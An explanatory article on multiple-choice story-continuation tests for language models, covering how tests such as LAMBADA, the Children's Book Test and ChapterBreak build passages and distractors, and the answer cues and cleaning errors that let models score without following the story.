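# Multiple-choice tests made from fiction: how the items are built and what goes wrong

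## What these tests are and why fiction is used

A multiple-choice continuation test measures how well a language model follows a story. The test maker cuts a piece of fiction at some point and shows the model the text up to the cut, along with several candidates for what comes next. The model has to pick the one the author wrote. Researchers have built such tests since the early 2010s, first with single missing words and later with whole sentences and chapter openings. They use them to compare models and to find out whether a model draws on distant parts of a long text or only on the last few lines.

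### The parts of an item

An *item* is one question in such a test. The *passage* is the part of the story that the model sees before it chooses an answer. The *true continuation* is the option that counts as correct, usually the words the author wrote next. The other options are *distractors*, wrong answers meant to look plausible.

A model that picks at random from k options gets 1/k of the items right on average. This is the test's *chance accuracy*, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction, which subtracts chance accuracy b from the score y and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, giving (y − b)/(1 − b), with a minimum of zero. A score of 70% becomes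 0.4 on a two-option test and 0.6 on a four-option test.

Chance accuracy is an average, and scores on short tests can differ from it considerably. Someone who guesses blindly on 100 four-option items will usually get between 17 and 33 right. A model that tends to choose the distractors can also score below chance.

### An invented example

The following item is an invention, for illustration only. Call it the boat item.

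> Before Marta's brother went to sea, he made her promise not to sell their father's boat. By March the roof was leaking and the bank had written twice. On Friday a man from the next village walked down to the harbour and counted out four hundred crowns on the upturned hull. Marta looked at the money for a long time.

Which sentence comes next?

- **A.** Her brother came up the path in June with his bag on his shoulder and asked what there was to eat.
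- **B.** She told the man that half the boat was her brother's, and that her brother wanted it kept.
- **C.** She told the man that half the boat was her brother's, and that her brother wanted it sold.
- **D.** Marta smiled at her brother, and together they watched the sun set over the harbour, knowing that everything would be all right.

B is the true continuation. A comes from a later page of the same imaginary story, so it has the right people and the right voice, but it jumps three months and skips what happens with the man standing at the hull with his money. C is B with one word changed, which reverses the fact that the brother made Marta promise *not* to sell. D imitates the smooth, reassuring endings that language models tend to write, and it reads well but conflicts with the fact that the brother is at sea.

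A reader who remembers the first sentence can rule out both C and D. That reader could not have predicted B word for word, and Marta might well have taken the money, but the reader only has to choose which of these four sentences belongs.

### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some context, it assigns a probability to every word it knows, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the fragment "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" has joined the context the model predicts afresh, and "the" now gets 0.77. The two-word continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A whole sentence works the same way,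 one factor per word. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Long products of small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(option | passage) = log P(word 1 | passage) + log P(word 2 | passage, word 1) + …

Likelihood scoring computes this sum for each of the boat item's four options and takes the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. Each term is the logarithm of a number below 1 and is therefore negative, so extra words lower the sum. Qian and colleagues note that raw sums can favour short answers for this reason. B and C are the same length and differ only in their last word, so the choice between them depends on whether the model finds "kept" or "sold" likelier after "her brother wanted it". A model that has lost track of the promise might well favour "sold" because of all the money lying on the hull.

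### Five tests, 2012 to 2026

The first of these tests, *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling* (Zweig and Burges, 2012), took 1,040 sentences from five of Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes books, removed a word from each and offered five candidates to fill the gap. The Children's Book Test, from *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), supplies twenty sentences from a children's book and ten candidates for a word missing from the twenty-first. The Story Cloze Test, from *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016), uses whole sentences as options, following a four-sentence story with one right ending and one wrong one. *CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) uses passages of up to 8,000 tokens that stop at the end of a chapter, and offers six chapter openings from the same work.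 The most recent test, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is meant to measure how well models represent the past. It has 866 questions built from 187 texts dating from 1831 to 1930, with three to seven distractors each.

The five tests are less alike than the list suggests. In the Holmes test and the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a word missing from a sentence, so it can use the text on both sides of the gap. *Chronologic* mixes fiction with letters, newspapers and textbooks, and the missing text in its gap-filling questions usually comes from the middle of a passage. In the Story Cloze Test, the model does have to identify what happens next, but Mostafazadeh and colleagues describe the stories as "nonfictional". Paid volunteers made them up and were told to stay close to everyday life. The sample stories they were given included one about a puppy who challenges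 a kitten to basketball, as an example of what to avoid, and one with the same events but with Bill and Sam, as an example of what to write. Of the five, only *CHAPTERBREAK* cuts existing narratives and tests the model on the text that follows.

### Why test makers chose fiction

Zweig and Burges observed that language models had mostly been used for speech recognition and translation, where a few neighbouring words are often enough to choose the right word. In speech recognition, the model has to separate words that sound alike, such as "bill" and "spill", which rarely appear in the same contexts. A test of anything deeper needed text whose parts depend on one another over a distance, and the first reason for using novels was that they contain a lot of it. The fan fiction in *CHAPTERBREAK* averages 42,000 words a work, and Hill and colleagues chose children's books because a clear narrative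 structure makes the role of context easier to see.

Stories also contain people who want things. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), a survey of narrative tests, adopts a definition in which a narrative needs someone who does something, somewhere, at some time, for some reason. Continuation items are possible only because characters have reasons. Marta's promise and her leaking roof give her opposing reasons to act, and a reader who knows about both has grounds for preferring some next sentences to others. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still uses a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, on the grounds that choosing the coherent ending requires a model to track the characters and how events cause and follow one another.

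A given item may require only some of this. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected passages from novels whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. People had to supply the word themselves, with no options to choose from. In more than 80% of the passages they kept, the word had appeared earlier in the text, and 48% of the missing words were proper nouns. Verbs were rare. The researchers suspected that people find it harder to track sequences of events than to work out who or what a sentence refers to, at least in this task. So a test can use fiction and require the wider context, yet still mostly measure whether the solver knows which character is present.

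The remaining reasons are practical. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, holds thousands of novels that are out of copyright, and Zweig and Burges chose it so that they could share their data freely. Nobody has to write the correct options either, because a program can take them directly from the novels. Hill and colleagues turned 98 books into 669,343 training questions this way. For *Chronologic* there was hardly an alternative, because no living person can reliably answer in the language of the 1870s.

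A story's author supplies the answer for free, but someone still has to check whether a reader could work it out. When Paperno and colleagues paid people to do this, only about one candidate passage in 25 passed every stage, and each passage they kept cost $1.24.

### Continuations and questions about a story

Many other tests of story understanding use questions. Liu and colleagues set the Story Cloze Test beside CosmosQA, which has questions about unstated causes and effects in narratives from personal blogs. *SagaScale* (2026) takes a similar approach to full-length novels. A language model receives extracts and must write a question about the characters or plot that has one objective answer.

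For the boat story, a comprehension question might be "Where is Marta's brother on Friday?" The answer, at sea, follows from the passage, and anyone who disputes it can be shown the line. The continuation item tests the same fact less directly, since a solver who has missed it may choose D. But nothing in the passage proves B, which is correct because the author wrote it, and Sun and colleagues point out that authors often set out to surprise their readers. The answer to a continuation item is therefore more like a historical fact, one of several things that could have happened.

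The two formats also differ in who decides what to test. A question writer chooses something in particular, such as a motive or the order of two events. When a novel is cut to make a prediction item, nobody makes that choice, and the item tests whatever the novelist happened to need at that point. Paperno and colleagues count this in favour of prediction, which they think can probe almost any aspect of understanding. But it also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Choosing A in the boat item could mean several things. Choosing C over B suggests that the test-taker lost track of the promise, but only because C was written as a distractor for that purpose.

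Some items fall between continuation and comprehension questions. *BOOKMARKS* (2026) includes 284 multiple-choice questions from a story-based video game, and one asks for the correct continuation of a character's statement about a switched phone. It has the form of a continuation item but tests comprehension, because the player is supposed to work out the answer from evidence gathered earlier in the game.

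### The central difficulty

The boat item shows how a model can choose the right option without having followed the story. Hamilton and colleagues report that most narrative tests rely on multiple choice and that researchers increasingly consider the format an unreliable way to estimate comprehension.

Two of the four options, B and C, are nearly identical, most likely because someone made one by editing the other. The true continuation is the natural one to edit, so the answer is probably B or C, and a solver who hasn't read the passage can raise their chance from 25% to 50% by guessing between them. A feature that points to the correct option without the solver having to understand the passage is an *answer cue*. The Holmes test also had answer cues. Zweig and Burges found that a rule using only how well each candidate predicted the next two words scored about 43%, where chance was 20%.

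A model can also answer correctly from memory. If the boat story were well known, a model might have seen it in training and could recognise B as the next sentence without weighing Marta's promise. This is *memorisation*, the ability to reproduce or recognise text because it was in the training data, and the free books that made these tests cheap are especially exposed to it. Zweig and Burges saw the problem in 2012. They typed one of their test sentences into Bing with the key word left out, and the top result was the complete sentence.

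A test-taker can also rely on general fluency, a good sense of which sentence tends to follow which. Paperno and colleagues report that Hill and colleagues analysed a sample of passages from the Children's Book Test after building it, and found that when people could guess the missing word from the full context, they could often guess it from the last sentence alone. The boat item has the same weakness. After a man lays out money and a woman stares at it, a sentence that starts "She told the man" is a natural next step, whatever anybody promised. A test-taker can rule out A and D on that basis, and a random guess between "kept" and "sold" will be right half the time.

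## Choosing the passage and where to cut it

The boat item is weak partly because the passage stops just before Marta has to answer the man. If the test maker had included her answer and stopped at the end of that Friday, the next sentence could have been about the roof, the bank or a ship coming in. A solver would have needed more of the story to choose, and might have had no basis for choosing. Before cutting a passage, though, the test maker has to pick the books and clean the files, and mistakes at either stage can give away answers before anyone has written a distractor.

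### Picking the books

One common source is PG-19, which *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) introduced. It holds 28,752 Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, a cut-off that avoids international copyright problems. The books average 69,000 words.

PG-19 contains a lot besides novels. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, labelled 49 of its books by hand and counted 30 as non-fiction. A program that picks passages from PG-19 at random will therefore often pick from a textbook or a magazine. For the better of the two models they tested, text more than about 2,000 tokens back helped little overall, but on fiction it kept helping up to around 5,000 tokens back.

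Fan fiction avoids the problem because all of it is narrative. For *CHAPTERBREAK*, Sun and colleagues kept English works that had at least 10,000 words and more than ten chapters, and that their writers had rated suitable for general audiences. The Story Cloze Test's commissioned stories need almost no cleaning, but they are only five sentences long, so a solver has no distant events to remember.

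Paperno and colleagues built LAMBADA, a missing-word test, from BookCorpus, a set of free self-published books from Smashwords. They wanted unpublished novels so that general knowledge and outside sources would be of little help. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) later found little non-fiction in the collection, but only 7,185 different books among its 11,038 files. Duplicates can put the same novel in both the training and test sets. Paperno and colleagues removed duplicates and possibly offensive material, which left 5,325 novels, and then assigned each novel entirely to one set.

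### Cleaning the text

Chapter numbers are the most obvious leak, because a model can pick the right chapter opening by counting. The 2021 paper by Sun and colleagues describes a model predicting the heading "Chapter V" in the novel *Keith of the Border*, 2,300 tokens after the heading "Chapter IV". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the log probability of the correct numeral fell by more than 10, which means the model considered that numeral over 20,000 times less likely. To prevent counting, all six options in *CHAPTERBREAK* carry the same chapter number.

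Fan fiction also comes with authors' notes. A remark at the top of a chapter, such as "sorry for leaving you on that cliff", would let a solver connect it to the previous chapter without understanding the story. Sun and colleagues deleted the marked notes and summaries but left in the comments that some authors insert in the story.

Text from scanned books can also give away the answer through running heads and duplicate pages. Running heads are the lines printed at the top of each page, and they end up in the middle of the text once the page breaks are gone. If the running head is the chapter's title, it shows which option comes from the same chapter as the passage. Pages scanned twice are worse, because the passage may then already contain the true continuation. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removed running heads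 from nearly a million Harvard Library volumes. They also searched for *nearly* identical pages, since two scans of one page usually produce slightly different text.

They leave individual scanning errors uncorrected and keep curly and straight quotation marks as they found them. That is sensible for an archive, but a test maker who adds distractors from elsewhere needs to fix both. If the true continuation has curly quotes and the other options have straight ones, anyone can pick it out without reading the story. A scanning error can instead make the true continuation look improbable to the model.

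Cleaning can make a book unreadable. This happened to an annotated *Canterbury Tales* in the PG-19 collection, where the line-by-line notes ran into the verse. Sun and colleagues noticed the problem because models did worse on a set of 50 books that included it than on another 100 from the same collection. The gap was about 10 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and it shrank to about 3 when they removed that book.

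### How much to show and how much to ask for

| Test | Text the solver sees | What the solver has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | 20 sentences and an incomplete 21st | the missing word |
| LAMBADA | about 75 tokens | the last word |
| Story Cloze Test | 4 sentences | the final sentence |
| Full-stop test of 2021 | up to 8,000 tokens | the next 128 tokens |
| *CHAPTERBREAK* | up to 8,000 tokens | the first 128 tokens of the next chapter |

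A single missing word is easy to mark, but it can only test what fits in a word. A longer continuation contains more evidence about the plot but also more of the author's style, which can decide the answer. Underwood and colleagues encountered this problem with the historical prose in *Chronologic*. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model trained mostly on modern text, answered only 8.6% of the gap-filling questions correctly, which is below chance. The options were long enough for style to determine their probability, and the model gave modern-sounding distractors a higher probability than what people really wrote. A version trained further on period text reached 36.2%.

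### What each cut tests

The simplest method is to cut at any full stop. In a 2021 paper, Sun and colleagues did this for about 7,000 items, using five random stretches of the same book as distractors. Showing the language models they tested more than 2,000 tokens of the book did not improve the models' choices. Those models, which are now old, may have been unable to use the extra text, or the last page before the cut may be enough to identify the right continuation at most full stops.

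*CHAPTERBREAK* helps to separate the two explanations because it compares several kinds of cut using the same model, which Sun and colleagues had trained specifically to choose continuations. In one set of items, the true continuation opened with a quotation mark, so the cut usually fell inside a conversation. In another, it had a phrase such as "because" or "due to" near its start. Given only the last 256 tokens of the passage, the model got more than 80% of each kind right, but only 31% of the items cut at chapter breaks in fan fiction. Extending the passage to 8,000 tokens raised its accuracy by about 15 percentage points at chapter breaks, but by only about 1.5 points on the "because" items. So the type of cut matters a great deal, and a line of dialogue is often a reply to the line before it, as Marta's is.

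A chapter break doesn't guarantee that the solver needs the earlier story, however. When Sun and colleagues labelled 300 breaks by hand, 62% of the new chapters carried on within a day of the old one, 64% stayed with the same main character, and 68% changed location. Among the 89 breaks where every model chose wrongly, the location changed in 64%, slightly less often than in the whole sample, so the figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that changes of location are particularly hard. There is better evidence that changes of character are hard, since they occurred in 43% of those 89 breaks and 36% of the whole sample.

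Some chapter breaks may be unpredictable. If the next chapter opens in another city with people the reader has never met, the passage may give no reason to choose it over the wrong answers. Nobody knows how common this is in *CHAPTERBREAK*, which ruled out a human trial as too expensive because paid readers would have had to read thousands of words per item without skimming.

### LAMBADA's human filter

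Paperno and colleagues dealt with the problem by having people try every item. They took short extracts from novels, each with just enough whole sentences to reach 50 tokens, followed by one more sentence with its last word missing. Four simple language models went first. If any of them gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more (about 1 in 570), the researchers threw the passage out as too easy. More than 200,000 of the remaining passages then went to paid readers:

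1. One reader saw the whole passage and guessed the word. This removed 84–86% of the passages.
2. A second reader did the same, and wrong guesses removed another 6–7% of the original number.
3. Up to ten attempts followed from readers who saw only the final sentence, with three guesses allowed per sentence. If anyone found the word, the passage was out, which removed a further 3–5%.

The resulting dataset, LAMBADA, has 10,022 passages, nearly all of them fiction. In one, several people are discussing a craftsman, and the last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," followed by "said" and a gap. That sentence alone doesn't show who is speaking, but a reader of the whole conversation can work out that it is Gabriel's turn. Quoted speech appears in 71% of the passages, up from 61% before the human filter, so an item cut in the middle of dialogue can require context, provided someone checks each one.

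The filter also changed what the test measures. The missing word appeared earlier in the text in fewer than 15% of passages before filtering and in more than 80% afterwards. Readers evidently found it much easier to find the word in the passage than to think of a new one. Picking the right word still takes some understanding, since choosing a random capitalised word from the passage succeeds only 7.3% of the time.

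In 2016 that crude rule beat every language model Paperno and colleagues tried. The best model scored 0.1%, although another scored 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels. The researchers acknowledged that the scores were near zero partly because they had selected passages on which similar models failed.

Models have since passed those scores. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports 40.0% for a model trained on a hobby budget with only 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Olmo 3* (2025) compares twelve models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, eleven of which score between 74.8% and 79.6%. Size makes little difference at this level, since Google's Gemma 2 gets 76.3% with 9 billion parameters and 76.9% with 27 billion. The highest score in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is 80.9%, for Falcon Mamba. LAMBADA can still be used to distinguish small models from large ones, but it is no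 longer much help in ranking the large ones.

The missing fifth may not reflect a weakness in the models. At step 2, readers failed on more than a third of the words that a first reader had just guessed. A word passes the filter after two correct guesses, and one or both can be lucky, so a third reader would probably have missed some of the words that passed.

Some reported LAMBADA scores are also not comparable with the rest. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports more than 80% for two models, but they only had to predict the last token. When the missing word is a long name made up of several tokens, the model is given the start of the name and only has to complete it. The report warns against comparing these figures with published LAMBADA scores.

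### Finding chapter breaks automatically

Unlike fan fiction archives, Project Gutenberg's plain text files don't record where each chapter begins, so for *CHAPTERBREAK* Sun and colleagues searched the PG-19 books for lines beginning with "chapter". This produced 241 items from 17 books, compared with 46 books from the same source that supplied dialogue items. The rule misses a chapter headed only "XII" or "The Storm", and it can also match a line in the table of contents.

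Pethe, Kim and Skiena (2020), in *Chapter Captor*, built a more elaborate heading detector for English fiction. It first sets aside the preface and contents pages, using blank space and keywords. A small language model then reads the rest in windows of 120 tokens and scores how likely each token is to belong to a heading. Lines containing the top-scoring 10% of tokens become candidates, and each must match one of 1,015 patterns of words like "Chapter", numerals, punctuation and titles. If the chapter numbers jump from 6 to 8, the program searches for a 7 in the same format. Finally, it deletes any supposed heading that falls between two consecutive chapter numbers and differs from them in format.

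On 640 test books, 78% of the headings the system reported were real, and it found 78% of those that existed. When the language model was used alone, only 2% of its candidates were correct, so the system's accuracy comes mostly from the patterns. True performance is probably above 78%, because the researchers checked the results against heading tags in Gutenberg's web editions, and some of those tags were wrong.

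The remaining errors matter for a test. If the detector misses a heading, a chapter number stays in the middle of a passage. If it classifies a telegram in capitals as a heading, the passage is cut mid-scene, and an item meant to require the whole story may be answerable from the last line alone. The final deletion step can also remove a genuine "Interlude" between chapters 4 and 5.

Pethe and colleagues then removed the headings and tried to find the breaks from the prose alone. Their best method scored 0.453 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.052 for evenly spaced guesses. Chapter breaks are therefore partly recognisable from the surrounding text. A test maker who cuts at one should not take the distractors from the middle of other chapters, because the true continuation could stand out just by sounding like an opening.

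### Period, genre and language

The choice of books also limits what we can conclude from a score. A test from PG-19 covers nothing after 1918. In BookCorpus, about a quarter of the files are romances and another 600 are in a folder for vampire stories. *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (2023) treats PG-22, a newer Gutenberg set, as very different from PG-19, also from Gutenberg, in subject and style. Cutting at chapter breaks favours older novels further because they have more chapters. Pethe and colleagues found about 30 per novel for authors born between 1800 and 1875, and a steady decline for authors born later.

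Underwood and colleagues tried to correct for such biases by hand. They began with a random selection from *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), the original release of the Harvard scans, and rejected well-known authors, whom models are more likely to have memorised. Then they looked for perspectives that were scarce in the sample and added works by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and books in English from publishers in India, Ireland, China and Japan. About two-thirds of the questions still date from 1881 or later, and the researchers note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

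The largest gap is in language coverage. LAMBADA, *CHAPTERBREAK* and *Chronologic* are all in English, although about half of the Harvard collection is not. Some of the tools also depend on English. For example, a search for lines beginning with "chapter" finds nothing in a Russian novel. Many languages have few books available to cut passages from. The Harvard collection covers about 250 languages, but Lowry-Duda and colleagues could find 30 books in only 82 of them.

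## Wrong options taken or edited from real books

A novel supplies the true continuation, but test makers have to supply the wrong options. The first test makers took these from real text too, either by changing a word in the author's sentence or by borrowing words and passages from elsewhere. This takes little work and avoids the habits that people and language models have when inventing wrong answers. But a program that selects real text also follows rules, and a solver can sometimes infer the answer from those rules.

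### Replacing a word: the Sherlock Holmes test

For the Holmes test, Zweig and Burges used an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a large collection of text. Their collection was about 540 Project Gutenberg texts, mostly nineteenth-century novels. They made each item in six steps:

1. Pick a sentence with a fairly rare word in it, one that accounts for fewer than 1 in 10,000 words. In "It is really the most extraordinary and inexplicable business", that word is "extraordinary".
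2. Give the model only the two preceding words, "the most", and have it propose 150 other rare words. "Handsome" and "luminous" are two of them.
3. Drop the sentence if the model scores the original word above all 150 proposals, since the item would be too easy.
4. Score each proposal by how well it and the word before it predict the next word. After "most handsome", for instance, "and" might have a probability of 0.012.
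5. Keep the 30 proposals with the highest scores.
6. Have a person choose the best four.

The first five steps look at only four consecutive words, so a proposal makes sense in the rest of the sentence only by chance. Some proposals are ungrammatical and others are synonyms of the right answer, and the person in step 6 has to remove both. The original word must be so much better than the other four that someone could write down a reason that would persuade most reasonable people. One item reads "Was she his ___, his friend, or his mistress?" and offers "client", "musings", "discomfiture", "choice" and "opportunity". The answer is "client" because, like "friend" and "mistress", it refers to a person.

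Zweig and Burges wanted the test to hold up against someone who knew exactly how they had made it, so they tried to exploit the procedure themselves. The weak point was step 4, which selects distractors that predict the next word well. Conan Doyle chose his words for other reasons, so a solver who always picks the option that predicts the next word *worst* scores 38%, where chance is 20%. The rule that reached 43% combines this trick with a score for the word after the next one.

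One person who had no part in the project answered 91 of 100 sample questions correctly. The best program that Zweig and Burges tried scored 49%. It chose the candidate most closely related in meaning to the other words in the sentence, regardless of their order. Neural networks soon did better. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) reports 54.7% for a network that used ten words of context, and *Recurrent Memory Networks for Language Modeling* (2016) reports 69.2%, up from the previous record of 58.9%. The solver sees only one sentence per question in the Holmes test, so all of this progress is within single sentences.

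If the procedure were applied to the last word of option B in the boat item, the n-gram model would use only the words "wanted it" and might propose "sold", "mended" and "burned". "Sold" is a good distractor because Marta's promise rules it out, but "mended" is a bad one because a brother who wants the boat kept may well want it mended too. The model can't distinguish the two cases, so using the procedure on longer passages would require someone to read the passage for every item.

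### Candidates from the passage: the Children's Book Test

Hill and colleagues automated the whole process by taking the wrong options from the passage. Language software first labels the words in the 21 sentences as names, common nouns, verbs or prepositions. The program then picks nine random words from the passage that are the same type as the missing word. Every option comes from the story, so none stands out as foreign.

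In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper dislikes female teachers and will make trouble. Mr. Cropper then drives her home and is polite, and Esther feels relieved. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The answer is Baxter. It is a good question because a solver has to remember who gave the warning. A solver who just picked the most frequent name would choose Cropper, who appears in four of the twenty sentences, while Baxter appears in one.

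The distractors are much weaker than the question. The passage contains only three suitable names, so the program filled the remaining places with common nouns such as "fingers" and "spite". "Mr." rules out Esther. That leaves two plausible options out of ten, and a guess between them is right half the time.

The results differ sharply by type of word:

| Solver | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
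|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0% | 64.4% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| People, all 21 sentences | 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8% | 54.1% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| LSTM, all 21 sentences | 41.8% | 56.0% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Best memory network | 66.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Most frequent candidate in the passage | 33.5% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 27.5% |

Reading the earlier sentences raised people's scores by 30 percentage points when the missing word was a name, 17 for a common noun, 11 for a verb and only 3 for a preposition. So how much of the story an item requires depends largely on the type of word that the program removes. The earlier sentences gave almost no improvement on any type for the LSTM, a neural network that reads one word at a time. An average over all four types would have hidden this, because the LSTM did so well on verbs and prepositions.

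It even beat people on prepositions. Hill and colleagues suspect that several of the prepositions offered were sometimes correct and that people preferred a less common one. A character can sit *on*, *by* or *under* many things, and drawing the wrong options at random from the same passage doesn't exclude prepositions that also fit.

The last row of the table shows that always choosing the candidate that occurs most often in the passage gets a third of the names right, compared with 10% by chance. An author keeps returning to the main characters, but the distractors are drawn at random, so a character who appears once is as likely to be drawn as a main character. A test maker could weaken this cue by choosing distractors that occur about as often as the answer.

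The memory network also relied on matching short phrases rather than on the plot. It stored a few words on either side of each mention of a candidate and found the mention whose surrounding words best matched those around the gap. This was enough to get two-thirds of the names right.

*Embracing data abundance* (2016) describes a group of models that did far better after training on a much larger set of similar questions. The researchers gave people 50 name items and 50 noun items that these models had got wrong, and people answered 66% of the name items and 82% of the noun items correctly. People had scored only about 82% on Hill and colleagues' ordinary sample, so the original human scores may be too low. But 50 items of each type is a small sample, and some items may be easier for machines.

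Taking candidates from the passage doesn't work for whole sentences, because a reader can dismiss a sentence that has already appeared. Models don't always rule out such sentences. In *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models*, Ippolito, Grangier and colleagues (2020) trained a model to choose the next sentence of a story and found that it often gave very high scores to sentences it had just read.

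### Openings of later chapters: ChapterBreak

*CHAPTERBREAK* uses longer options, all from the same work. After a passage of up to 8,000 tokens, Sun and colleagues offer the first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of the next chapter and of five later chapters, so random guessing would score 16.7% on average. The test has 241 items from Project Gutenberg books and 7,355 from 1,202 works of fan fiction.

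Sun and colleagues illustrate the task with Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, whose hero, Billy Pilgrim, travels involuntarily through time. Well into the passage, a licence plate from 1967 establishes that Billy is now forty-four. About 3,000 words later he is on a prison train in wartime Germany, and the chapter ends with his return to 1967, on the night a flying saucer kidnaps him. In the true continuation, Billy is forty-four and can't sleep on the night of his daughter's wedding. One distractor describes how aliens from Tralfamadore see the universe, and another describes wartime trains. Both are in Vonnegut's style, and the second continues the subject of the last few pages. A reader who has connected Billy's age with 1967 has a good reason to reject them.

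The scores from 2022 are low:

| Model | Parameters | Maximum input in tokens | Gutenberg books | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Transformer | 516 million | 8,000 | 25% | 24% |
| Routing Transformer | 490 million | 8,000 | 22% | 24% |
| BigBird | 128 million | 4,000 | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-3 (200 items in all) | 175 billion | 2,000 | 36% | 28% |
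| SuffixLM | 87 million | 10,000 | 52% | 41% |

The first five are ordinary language models, which Sun and colleagues tested with likelihood scoring. With 241 book items, the margin of error is about 5 or 6 points either way, so the order of the first four models in the book column means little. The fan-fiction column is more reliable, and there these models did only slightly better than chance.

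SuffixLM is the specially trained model that Sun and colleagues also used to compare different kinds of cut. It divides a text into segments of 128 tokens, turns each segment into a list of numbers, and predicts the list for the next segment. It was trained to distinguish the real next segment from others, so its training resembled the test more closely than the other models' training did. Sun and colleagues call its score an upper bound, but without a human score for comparison, it is only the best score they obtained.

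They also tested how much each model's score improved when it was given more of the story. SuffixLM's score on fan fiction rose from 31% with 256 tokens to 46% with 8,000. The 46% is higher than its score in the table because this version had further training on such stories. The Routing Transformer gained only about 1.4 points over the same range, even though it was designed for long texts. GPT-3's score was still rising at its limit of about 2,000 tokens. SuffixLM's gain suggests that the distant text contained useful evidence that the Routing Transformer didn't use.

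Models that predicted text better were not reliably better at choosing between openings. On the book items, perplexity on the true openings was 56 for BigBird, 72 for the Routing Transformer and 78 for GPT-2 (lower is better), yet all three chose correctly between 22% and 27% of the time. Sun and colleagues emphasise that GPT-2 beat the Routing Transformer despite its worse perplexity, but one percentage point on this test is only two or three items.

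### Later results on ChapterBreak

*Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* reports that its model scored 40.5% on the fan-fiction items without any training on the task. The model reads 1,000 tokens directly and can look up earlier parts of the story in a searchable memory. A similar model without the memory scored 18.4%, barely above chance. Part of the improvement may come from extra training, since a different memory design with the same amount of extra training reached 28.7%. Most of the gain remained when the passage was cut from 8,000 tokens to 4,000, where the model scored 37.7%.

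*Beyond Prompts* (2024) turned some of the fan-fiction items into part of a long chat. The model receives the story page by page, then the six openings one after another, and replies with the number of its choice. The researchers first tried the items themselves and kept only four. They found some nearly impossible because the next chapter moved to other people, another place or another time without any hint in the passage.

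Even those items needed cleaning. Sun and colleagues had tried to give all six options the same chapter number, but they evidently missed some, because many of the openings still contained their own. A solver could have found the answer by counting, although none of the models seemed to do so. Four items are far too few to measure how well a model follows stories. The cleaning problem is the more useful finding, because a newer model that does use the chapter numbers may get a high score on the full set without following the story.

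### Same book or another book

For the Gutenberg items, Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the five later openings with text from other works. SuffixLM then answered almost every item correctly, especially when the distractors came from fan fiction. Names alone would be enough to answer many such items. If the passage is about Billy Pilgrim and only one option mentions Billy, a reader can choose it without knowing what has happened to him. Spelling, period and tone can reveal the answer to the other items.

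Ippolito and colleagues compared distractors from the same book with distractors from a whole collection of self-published novels. Given eight sentences, their model ranked the true next sentence against many others. The true sentence came in the top ten 22.5% of the time against 10,000 random distractors from the whole collection, 7.4% of the time against 100,000, and 7.8% of the time against all the other sentences in the same book. The collection has about 45 million sentences in 7,000 books, or roughly 6,400 per book. The sentences from a single book were therefore about as hard for the model as 100,000 from anywhere in the collection.

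A model can miss a clue that tells a person an option is wrong. Ippolito and colleagues ran a similar test on the short commissioned stories behind the Story Cloze Test. In one story, a girl called Becky wraps herself in a blanket on a cold night. The model's top-ranked ending had "Laura" shivering in a blanket, while the true ending, "Becky finally got warm", ranked 3,028th. The model's sentence representations barely distinguished common first names. A test maker who used this model to measure difficulty would have rated the Laura ending an excellent distractor, although any reader would reject it at once because of the wrong name.

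Taking wrong options from the same book removes these cues, but some sentences fit almost anywhere. In the novels, 14% of sentences had five words or fewer, and Ippolito and colleagues found many like "Yes." and "he said." near the top of the rankings. "Yes." works well as the next sentence after Marta has looked at the money for a long time. A longer extract is less likely to fit by accident, but a chapter that opens with a character waking up the next morning can follow many others.

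Wrong options taken from later text also reveal how the story continues. Option A in the boat item reveals that Marta's brother comes home in June. In *CHAPTERBREAK* all five distractors come from later chapters, so the true continuation is always the earliest of the six options. If one option mentions a wedding, another a baby and a third the baby's first day at school, a solver can start to order them and choose the earliest without reading the passage. A chat model given all six together, as in *Beyond Prompts*, could do this, but the models in the 2022 experiments could not, because they scored each opening separately.

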